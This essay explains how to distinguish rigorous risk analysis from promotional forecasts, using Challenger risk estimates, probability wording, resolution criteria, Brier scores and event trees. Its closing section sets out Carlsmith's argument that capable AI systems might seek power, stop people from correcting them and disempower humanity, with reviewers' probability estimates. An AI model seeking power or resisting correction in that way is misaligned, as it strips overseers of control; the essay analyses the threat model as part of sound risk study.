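# Telling Rigorous Risk Analysis from Promotional Forecasting

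## What separates a risk analysis from a promotional forecast?

Risk analysis means working out what can go wrong with a machine, project or policy, how likely that is and how bad it would be, in order to inform a decision. Engineers developed its numerical methods from the 1960s onwards for missiles, airliners and nuclear reactors. In the looser practice of promotional forecasting, people who want money, customers, attention or support describe the future that their technology will bring, or the disaster that their warning will prevent. Both can include figures, dates and technical vocabulary, and readers usually have to judge them years before the outcome is known.

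The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the report of the presidential inquiry (the Rogers Commission), the physicist Richard Feynman compared two estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at about 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

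By the end of the shuttle program in 2011, there had been 133 successful missions and two fatal failures, or about one loss in 68 flights, according to Harry Jones's paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100,000 on each flight, the probability of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been roughly one in a million. At 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been about 39%.

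### What a reader could have checked before the launch

Management's number was visibly weak even before the accident. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had reviewed the record of solid-fuel rockets, the type that destroyed Challenger, and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, since early flights expose mistakes that engineers then fix. He wrote that great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle carried two of these rockets, which roughly doubles the risk per flight.

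NASA officials argued in a February 1985 safety document that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA had come to treat a target as an estimate, as its chief engineer more or less made clear after the accident. He told two House subcommittees that a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure was a "design objective" for the boosters, based on engineering judgement and not calculation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* (1986).

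An outside federal panel on the nuclear safety of space missions had already disputed NASA's estimate. After studying 1,903 past launches, it put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, and its chairmen testified that they could not stretch the data to match NASA's figure. Even the panel's rate was optimistic compared with an earlier study, described by Jones, that found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40. After that study, NASA simply decided to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000.

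The reasoning about particular parts was no better. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, in one case to a depth of a third of the radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all. Feynman compared the claim to finding a beam in a new bridge cracked a third of the way through and calling the bridge three times as strong as it needs to be. Officials predicted erosion with a curve fitted to scattered data, and some of the measurements were twice what the curve gave.

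NASA changed its rules for certifying the main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. Then inspectors found cracked turbine blades in a fuel pump after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and officials made 1,375 seconds the new limit. They also stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke right through. Feynman accepted that the engines might be safe on this basis, but objected that nobody knew whether cracks always grew slowly enough.

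The same agency did much better with the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each release as a hostile customer would, and everyone involved treated an error found during this testing as serious. Such errors were found only about six times in all. Feynman judged this work to be of the highest quality.

How much readers can check depends on who holds the documents. The public could not have seen most of this material in 1985, and even after the accident the panel's chairmen said the White House had told them not to speak without permission.

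The engineers' estimate was better grounded, but it may have been further off than people usually suppose, perhaps ten times too low for the early flights. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a Florida Today article on a later internal NASA study, which put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, ending with Challenger. If those odds were right, the shuttle had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, which it did, so either NASA was lucky or the later figures are somewhat too high. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) also found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights. It then fell by almost a factor of ten over the life of the programme, mainly because accidents showed engineers what to fix.

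### Two definitions

The standard definition of risk in engineering comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, and the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell was still citing it in 2025. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer fills one place in a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ): a scenario, its probability and its damage. The risk is then the whole set:

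R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

An analyst can sort the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The resulting curve shows the chance of harm at or above each level.

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula for risk, "probability times consequence", and preferred "probability *and* consequence". A 1 in 10 chance of one death and a 1 in 10 million chance of a million deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths, yet hardly anyone would plan for them in the same way.

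They also addressed a complaint from critics of a famous study of reactor accidents, that any list of scenarios is finite and the worrying ones are those nobody thought of. They proposed adding a category for all other scenarios and giving it a probability like any other. There is always some evidence for that probability, though it is thin, because we know that by definition none of these scenarios has happened yet. This approach only works if a probability can express a state of knowledge as well as a count of past events. They defined such a probability by comparison with drawing from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident that it will happen as that the coupon drawn will be numbered 632 or lower.

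A forecast is promotional when its main purpose is to win money, customers, attention or support, whether or not it is true. Sociologists have studied such statements for a couple of decades without treating them as lies. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises give many ventures in science and technology their momentum, especially before there is a product to sell, when somebody has to keep investors interested. The Expectations Network's *About the network* adds that early hype often turns out to be vastly out of proportion to the results. Pessimistic forecasts can also be promotional. Audétat (2022) asks in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* why pessimistic stories about AI have been so successful, and some critics go further and call such warnings marketing.

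A text can be both a risk analysis and a promotional forecast. NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 appeared in formal safety analyses, and Feynman suspected that it also helped to maintain funding. Jones notes that the shuttle was unpopular and often under threat, and that NASA inflated its promised performance to win support. But Feynman offered a second explanation, that managers sincerely believed the figure, and we can't tell from the number alone which explanation is right. Defining the two kinds of text by their function at least avoids having to establish what people believed.

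A promotional claim can also be true. During the Apollo programme, a NASA risk analysis put the chance of success below 5%. The agency's head feared the numbers would do irreparable harm and stopped such work. Apollo then landed crews on the Moon on schedule and lost nobody in space, so the official promise was right and the analysis was far too pessimistic. Jones credits the success to the engineers' awareness of the high risk, which made them careful. He may be right, but this is hard to test. NASA concluded instead that such calculations were too pessimistic, and designed the shuttle largely without them. In 1996 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recounted that the National Research Council had urged the agency to use them more after Challenger.

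### Five markers and where they come from

Readers can look for five features in how a claim is made, even when they can't tell whether the person making it is sincere and the outcome is years away.

1. The author gives explicit probabilities and conditions: a number for a clearly described event by a certain date, and whatever has to hold for the number to apply.
2. The author states a mechanism, meaning the chain of causes that would lead to the outcome, in steps that a critic can attack one at a time.
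3. The author acknowledges uncertainty, and shows how wide it is and whether it comes from chance, thin data, disagreement between experts or a model that may be wrong.
4. The author fixes updating rules in advance, by writing down before the evidence arrives which results would change the estimate, and in which direction.
5. Independent people red-team the claim. They have no stake in the answer, they try to find its faults, and readers can see what they found.

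NASA management's estimate had a number and very little else from this list. The shuttle's software team had the fifth marker in good order.

These five are a synthesis, not a standard issued by an official body, and most of the material comes from three sources. The most thorough is *Analysis Quality Test Battery*, a checklist from the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's main professional association. Lathrop, Roed and colleagues (2019) based its 66 tests on pitfalls they had seen in practice. The tests fall into 15 categories, lettered A to O, which range from how analysts frame the problem to whether they had enough time and money. Seventeen of the tests concern uncertainty. Analysts answer each test Yes, No or Not Applicable. For a Yes they summarize what they did, for a No they explain what the gap means for the decision, and for a Not Applicable they give a reason unless it is obvious.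 Lathrop and colleagues call the aim "Full Disclosure". They do not expect any real analysis to pass every test, but they insist that analysts answer all of them rather than a convenient selection.

A later version of the Risk Analysis Quality Test has 76 questions. *Defining and assessing risk analysis quality*, by Lathrop, Dikmen and colleagues, presents it as both a definition of quality and a "spotter" of shortfalls. In *Lessons identified from applications of the Risk Analysis Quality Test Release 1.0* (2024), reviewers tried the first release on analyses of microbial risk, threats to cultural property and software security, and it helped them find shortcomings in all three.

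Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, went at it from the other end and catalogued flaws. They sorted these into levels, and an assessment reaches a level only if it is free of every flaw belonging to the levels below:

- Level One, unrepeatable: a reviewer cannot reconstruct what the analysts did.
- Level Two, invalid: errors in the work swamp the uncertainty it is meant to measure.
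- Level Three, valid but inaccurate: errors may distort the result but probably do not dominate it.
- Level Four, accurate but challengeable: competent people still disagree, because the science does not settle the matter.

There is also an ideal level above these that nobody can reach. The order matters because a reviewer who cannot find out what method the analysts used should not be arguing about their data. Level Two flaws include a calculated accident rate far below the known rate and a result that exactly meets an outside target. NASA's figure fits the first description very well and arguably fits the second.

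The third source is less formal. Luke Muehlhauser, writing in 2017 for a grant-maker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, used the phrase "reasoning transparency" for writing that helps readers answer the question "How should I update my view in response to this?" He advises writers to open with their main conclusions, show which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. The support can be a careful reading of the studies, a quick skim or a vague impression from conversations, so long as the writer says which. He gives one of his own sentences, which includes "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", as an example of good practice.

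| Marker | Lathrop and colleagues want | Rae and colleagues count as a flaw | Muehlhauser wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities and conditions | A list of all important assumptions and their implications | Conclusions without numbers where the case calls for them | A degree of confidence for each major claim, sometimes as a probability |
| Mechanism | The causes of change in each scenario | Attention to only some of the causal pathways | The support behind each major claim |
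| Uncertainty | Every significant uncertainty in one place | Silence about uncertainty | Plain words about weak or unchecked support |
| Updating rules | A way to detect early warnings, where the context calls for one | No plan to track assumptions or keep the assessment current | Some account of what could change the author's mind |
| Red-teaming | Red teams for scenarios, independent review, disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest | No peer review | Openness about biases and conflicts of interest |

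Updating rules are the weakest fit. The two engineering sources call for analysts to keep watching, a weaker requirement than committing in advance to how they will respond to what they see. The stricter requirement comes more from pre-registration, in which scientists publish a prediction and its test before they have the result. Muehlhauser mentions pre-registration among the scientific habits that help readers.

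Readers have to judge a prediction of a very rare accident by the work behind it, because they cannot check the result. Rae and colleagues point out that if an analyst predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without an accident at the plant are next to no evidence that the prediction was right. But work that looks good can still be wrong. The lowest failure probability that Rae and colleagues had come across in their own careers was 1 in 10⁷², for a mechanical containment system. The figure was explicit, but the analysts had got it by assuming that twelve bolts would fail independently, when a single cause could break them all.

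None of these writers promises accuracy. Rae and colleagues call their model a hypothesis, though all but two of the flaws it lists turned up in the nine published peer reviews they checked it against. The Society for Risk Analysis warns on its *Risk Analysis Quality Test* page that nobody should take a completed test as a definitive statement of quality. Muehlhauser says readers need not assume his predictions are well calibrated, only that he has made clear what he is claiming and why. It is therefore hard to say whether the five markers show that a claim is likely to be true, or only that somebody could check it.

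## When is a forecast specific enough to check?

To check a forecast, a reader has to know which outcomes would make it wrong, and ordinary words about the future rarely specify them. If the founder of a robotics company says in 2026 that robots will "soon" run most warehouses, nobody can call the claim wrong even in 2035, because "soon" sets no deadline. Someone who calls an event "likely" can take credit if it happens and, if it doesn't, correctly point out that likely events sometimes don't happen. A claim that something "could" happen is the hardest to prove wrong, since almost anything could, but listeners may still take it as a warning or a promise.

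### One phrase, many probabilities

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds the agencies had meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planner, whose staff had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds.

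Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. They had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on how likely the attack was. The attack never came, and nobody could have told from the sentence whether the estimate had been a bad one.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table to fix the meanings. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They reserved "possible" for important events to which nobody could attach odds, and Kent listed "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms, so on his scheme a statement that something could happen gives no odds. The agencies never agreed to print the table in their estimates. A CIA colleague who surveyed how people used such terms found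 general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about the other terms, as Wark reports in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*.

American intelligence agencies have an official table that defines "likely" as 55–80% and "very unlikely" as 5–20%. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested whether it helps. They showed eight sentences from intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. To score each answer, they divided the overlap between the reader's range and the official one by the total span of the two. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they spanned, for a score of 53%.

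With words alone, the average overlap was 32%. A link to the official table raised it only to 39%, partly because fewer than half the people who had the link clicked on it. Printing the numbers in brackets beside the words raised it to 66%. Readers varied more over "unlikely" than over "likely". The readers were volunteers rather than officials who read such reports for a living, but Kent's colleagues had done no better with a phrase they had approved themselves.

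### Do numbers give a guess false authority?

Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", thought he was trying to give language "a bogus precision". The worry is reasonable, since NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 looked calculated but was a goal. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts put numbers beside their verbal judgements. The analysts resisted at first because they feared readers would think somebody had measured or calculated the figures. They got used to it, and the official who ran the trial reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgements and made the uncertainty easier to see.

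But a writer who chooses "probably" over "possibly" has already guessed the odds, and the word hides that guess from the reader without improving it. Kent made this complaint about "may well", which suggests odds the writer would be embarrassed to state. Wording can also affect readers' decisions. In an earlier experiment that Wintle and colleagues recount, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it worked as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Yet a separate group gave the two phrases the same probabilities.

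Numbers don't always make a forecaster more believable. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that numbers helped more than words when a forecaster gave an event a low probability and turned out wrong. Words did better when such a forecast turned out right, and the format made no difference for high-probability forecasts. A forecaster who worries about false precision can give a range or call the number a rough guess, and people can still compare it with what happened.

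### Making one vague sentence checkable

Anyone who wants to test the claim "AI will soon do most office work" has to settle what forecasters call the resolution criteria: the event, the threshold, the date, the data source, the judge and the edge cases.

The event needs to be defined first, because "do" is ambiguous. It could mean that AI is able to do the work or that employers have handed the work over to it, and these might happen years apart. If the speaker means ability, "office work" needs a list of tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, took its list from O*NET, an American database that breaks occupations down into tasks. The speaker could use O*NET's tasks for office and administrative support jobs, though this leaves out lawyers and accountants, who also work in offices.

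The threshold has to cover both how much of the work AI can do and how well. In the same survey, machines had to do more than 90% of tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a harder test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do. A system on the market must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times the human labour. For the office claim, "most" can mean more than half, and the standard can be matching the median worker at no extra cost.

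The date is easy to write and often missing. "Soon" might become 31 December 2029.

Checking a forecast also requires data. O*NET lists tasks but does not test machines on them, so an independent laboratory would have to draw a sample and have supervisors grade the work without knowing who or what had produced it. If nobody runs such a test, the question can't be answered, however carefully it is worded. Even good sources sometimes fail to provide the data. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 100 forecasting questions an expert checked were void. In two cases the named sources did not publish the figures, and in the third a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

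When measurement can't settle a question, someone has to judge the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether more than half of its own panel will agree that AGI exists. That question can be resolved, but the answer is a forecast of the panel's opinion, which is easy to confuse with a forecast of AGI itself. In an earlier result, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario, but the report presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario itself. The institute had to reword the result after criticism, according to an update quoted under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

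Edge cases are the situations that would otherwise start an argument later. *Forecasting AI Progress* excluded tasks that law or custom restricts to humans, such as serving on a jury. For office work, the obvious one is a system whose output a person has to correct. The finished question might read:

> By 31 December 2029, will an AI system on general sale match or beat the median paid worker, at no greater cost, on more than half of 200 tasks drawn at random from the 2026 O*NET list for office and administrative support jobs? A named laboratory runs the test, and a named panel of three settles disputes. Tasks that the law reserves for humans do not count. A task fails if a person has to correct the result. If no test has taken place by 31 March 2030, the question is void.

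This version is longer and duller than the original, but the speaker can now be shown to be wrong. It is also narrower. An AI system could pass on isolated tasks and still be very bad at running an office for a week, so a critic may fairly say that the question misses what people cared about. The solution is to add a second question about that and leave the first unchanged.

AI systems can now do much of this drafting about as well as people. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents turn news articles and company material into rough questions, add resolution criteria, and discard the weak ones, which left 1,499 of about 14,000. One question was whether US health authorities would report at least 2,000 measles cases for 2025. From a hand-checked sample, they estimate that about 4% of the questions were void, against about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions. The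 lead over Metaculus is uncertain, because the sample had three failures in 100, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 8%, and outside forecasters rejected about 8% of another sample as ambiguous or flawed.

AI agents also resolved the questions, with about 95% accuracy. They had the most trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened, since finding no news of it proves little. All these questions closed within about three months, which makes them much easier to write than a question about office work in 2029.

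### The same survey gives 2047 and 2116

Small changes in a definition can move a forecast by decades. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked 1,714 of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast for that gave a 50% chance by 2116.

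An occupation is roughly a set of tasks. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see why it would take another 69 years before they could do every occupation. Both questions included instructions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 versions of the survey, so it is not a fluke of one sample.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possible ones. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made people more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work only when they thought of whole jobs. Others may have read "full automation" as adoption despite the instructions. Specialists can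 make that last mistake. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the survey had told people to ignore.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Researchers asked for the year by which machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers equivalent to 34 years.

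Someone can therefore quote 2047 to alarm or excite investors, or 2116 to calm them, and report the survey accurately either way. Agreeing on a definition wouldn't end the argument, because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, people who share definitions, training and data still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Once a question has resolved, a forecaster needs a score that gives no reason to exaggerate. The most common is the Brier score, from a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the forecasts, and lower scores are better.

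Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the score is q². The score the forecaster should expect is:

E(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pq + q², which is the same as:

E(q) = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) comes from the unpredictability of the event, and the forecaster's announcement doesn't affect it. The other term, (q − p)², penalizes announcing a probability q that differs from the forecaster's actual belief p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so honest reporting gives the lowest expected score.

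| Announced forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score, true belief 70% | Expected score, true belief 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 | 0.0475 |

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome removes the incentive to exaggerate certainty. If the score were the plain gap, someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% and only 0.30 for forecasting 100%.

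Even with the Brier score, a forecaster who exaggerates scores better than an honest one more often than not on a single question. Someone who believes 70% but announces 95% will beat a colleague who honestly announces 70% whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Over ten such independent questions, the exaggerator still has about a 15% chance of finishing ahead. One famous correct prediction is therefore poor evidence of skill, and nobody will ever collect enough outcomes to score forecasts of very rare disasters.

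### Calibration is only half of accuracy

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Calibration is good, but a forecaster can have it and know almost nothing. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster must also tell likely events from unlikely ones, giving high probabilities of rain on days when it rains and low ones on days when it stays dry.

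The Brier score measures both at once, and statisticians can split it into its parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Refinement measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. In the questions from Bosse and colleagues, about 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always said 29% would have scored about 0.207. Among the AI models they tested, GPT-5 Mini had a slightly smaller calibration error than the larger GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), but it was worse at separating the events (refinement of 0.067 against 0.076) and had a worse overall score. When a company or pundit advertises good calibration, that therefore doesn't show how well they separate likely events from unlikely ones.

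### Forecasts that depend on a condition

Warnings are especially hard to check because people may act on them. Suppose an engineer tells a town that its dam will fail, and the town repairs the dam, which then holds. Her prediction was false, but she may have been right to make it. A conditional forecast would have been better, such as a 30% chance that the dam will fail within ten years if nobody repairs it. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts about AI to take this form, because officials who are given only a 20% chance of some event can't tell whether anything they do would change it.

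If the condition is not met, the forecast is void and nobody scores it. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, handle this by refunding the stakes. The rule is fair, but it lets speakers avoid being wrong by choosing conditions that are never met. Readers therefore need to know how likely the condition is, and what the forecaster expects if it is not met. Suppose the engineer adds that the town has a 75% chance of making the repair, and that a repaired dam has a 2% chance of failing. Her overall probability of failure is then 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 2%, or 9%, which can be scored whether or not the town makes the repair.

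People also tend to drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat its number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, assuming that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median expert gave that assumption only an 80% chance. Allowing for the 20% chance that it is false, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to exist falls between 2050 and 2065.

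A conditional forecast does not show that the condition causes the outcome. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses the example of whether the American economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. A forecaster could correctly answer yes even if the Democrats would do the economy no harm, because voters may turn to them when the economy is already bad. Statisticians distinguish P(B|A), the probability of B on learning that A has happened, from P(B|do(A)), the probability of B if somebody made A happen.

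The difference between a correlation and a causal effect can be large. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight notes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer and thinner and smoke less, and randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces deaths only a little, if at all.

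Dynomight criticized futarchy, a proposal to make decisions by following conditional prediction markets. One of the thought experiments has two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher market price, and bets on the other are refunded. A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B, because if B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will fall and they will get their money back. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts how a user of the betting site Manifold set up this market for real, and traders soon pushed B up to 90%. The economist Robin Hanson, who invented futarchy, replied with the post *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*.

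AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but conditional ones are harder for them. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. According to Alexander, experts still thought in November 2026 that AIs trailed the best human forecasters on such questions.

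In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test using a strategy game. They paused eight games and replayed each one 1,000 times from the pause, so they knew the true probability of every event and could score a forecast by the penalty derived above, (q − p)². They asked 24 AI models about the rest of the game, revealed one fact about what would happen, and asked again. Where the fact should have moved the answer by more than five points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move it, and on average their forecasts got no better. None beat a simple base rate taken from other games, even though that base rate ignored the new fact. The game itself was part of the problem, since the models also did worse than base rates on its ordinary mid-range questions. Most of the models also ran with little or no time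 to reason.

The models did better when Lee and colleagues described an action and asked for its effects. In a simulated epidemic, some share of the population received a vaccine, and the models predicted new infections. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable models tended to be more accurate. The researchers could measure the vaccine's effect by running the same epidemic with and without it. Nobody can do that outside a simulator, so a forecaster who thinks A would cause B needs either an experiment or a believable account of how A leads to B.

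## What does it mean to state a mechanism?

To state a mechanism is to lay out, step by step, the causes that would lead to the claimed outcome. In safety engineering, the chain usually begins with a hazard, a source of possible harm such as a tank of petrol. An initiating event comes next, such as a pump that fails to stop, and harm follows only if the safeguards also fail. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call this scenario building in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They want analysts to combine it with estimates of how likely and how bad each scenario is, because they argue that estimates made without scenarios leave gaps and that no one can weigh risks against costs using scenarios alone.

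### Two safeguards that share a float

An event tree starts with the initiating event and splits at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Suppose that about once every ten years, the pump at a fuel depot fails to stop. An alarm should then warn the operator, but it fails 5% of the time. If the alarm fails, a valve should shut automatically, but it fails 2% of the time. If the valve fails too, petrol spills and has a 10% chance of catching fire.

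| What happens | Calculation | Expected times per year |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm works and the operator stops the pump | 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.095 |
| The alarm fails but the valve shuts | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.98 | 0.0049 |
| Both fail and the petrol spills without burning | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| Both fail and the spill catches fire | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.00001 |

On these figures the depot can expect one fire every 100,000 years. But the calculation assumes that the valve is no more likely to fail when the alarm has failed. Suppose that both depend on the same float to measure the petrol level, and that the float sticks 1% of the time. The alarm still fails 5% of the time overall and the valve 2%, so an engineer who looked only at their separate failure rates would not notice the problem. But the chance that both fail together has risen from 0.1% to just over 1%, and the depot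 can expect a fire more often than once every 10,000 years. The analysts who calculated a failure probability of 1 in 10⁷² for a containment system also wrongly assumed that its twelve bolts would fail independently.

The analyst should have asked how often the valve fails when the alarm has already failed. With the shared float, the answer is about 21%, not 2%. For a chain of three steps, the correct rule is:

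P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, because the analyst has to imagine a world in which several things have already gone wrong.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the case for an AI catastrophe as a chain of this kind. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A capable system with the wrong goals would therefore have a reason to gain power and to stop people from correcting it. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is also hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

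He is concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. And they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He argues that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
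3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them (65%).
5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which roughly means that it will drastically reduce how good humanity's future could be (95%).

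Each percentage after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Multiplying them gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% because, although developers don't directly control or understand the goals of the systems they train, they can limit what a system is able to do, and ordinary testing should expose many problems. He also had doubts about the fourth premise, because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and about the fifth, because $1 trillion of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, is still very far from the end of human control.

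He asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative, and thought the premises were too imprecise for a prediction market. When he tried low and high values for each premise, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't include new figures for the six premises.

Open Philanthropy also invited reviews from about a dozen people, and later paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The totals varied widely. The philosopher David Thorstad's came to 0.00002%, while that of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was 77% or more, nearly four million times as high. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares also gave quick figures for each of the six premises.

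| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 69% | 1% |

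The superforecasters' median estimates for each premise show where they disagreed with Carlsmith, which the totals (5% for Carlsmith and 1% for the superforecasters) do not. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. They doubted that dangerous systems would do $1 trillion of damage even if people built them, and they doubted even more that such damage would end with humanity losing power. Their medians do not multiply to their total, because the person with the median answer differs from one question to the next.

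### Does splitting a claim into steps shrink it?

Soares reached 77% with a three-premise version of the argument and 69% with all six premises, although he had learned nothing new about AI in between. He suspected that something similar had lowered Carlsmith's answer much more. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain by giving every step about 50%, three steps multiply to about 12.5% and six to about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Another reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, was surprised that his own answers multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of per cent.

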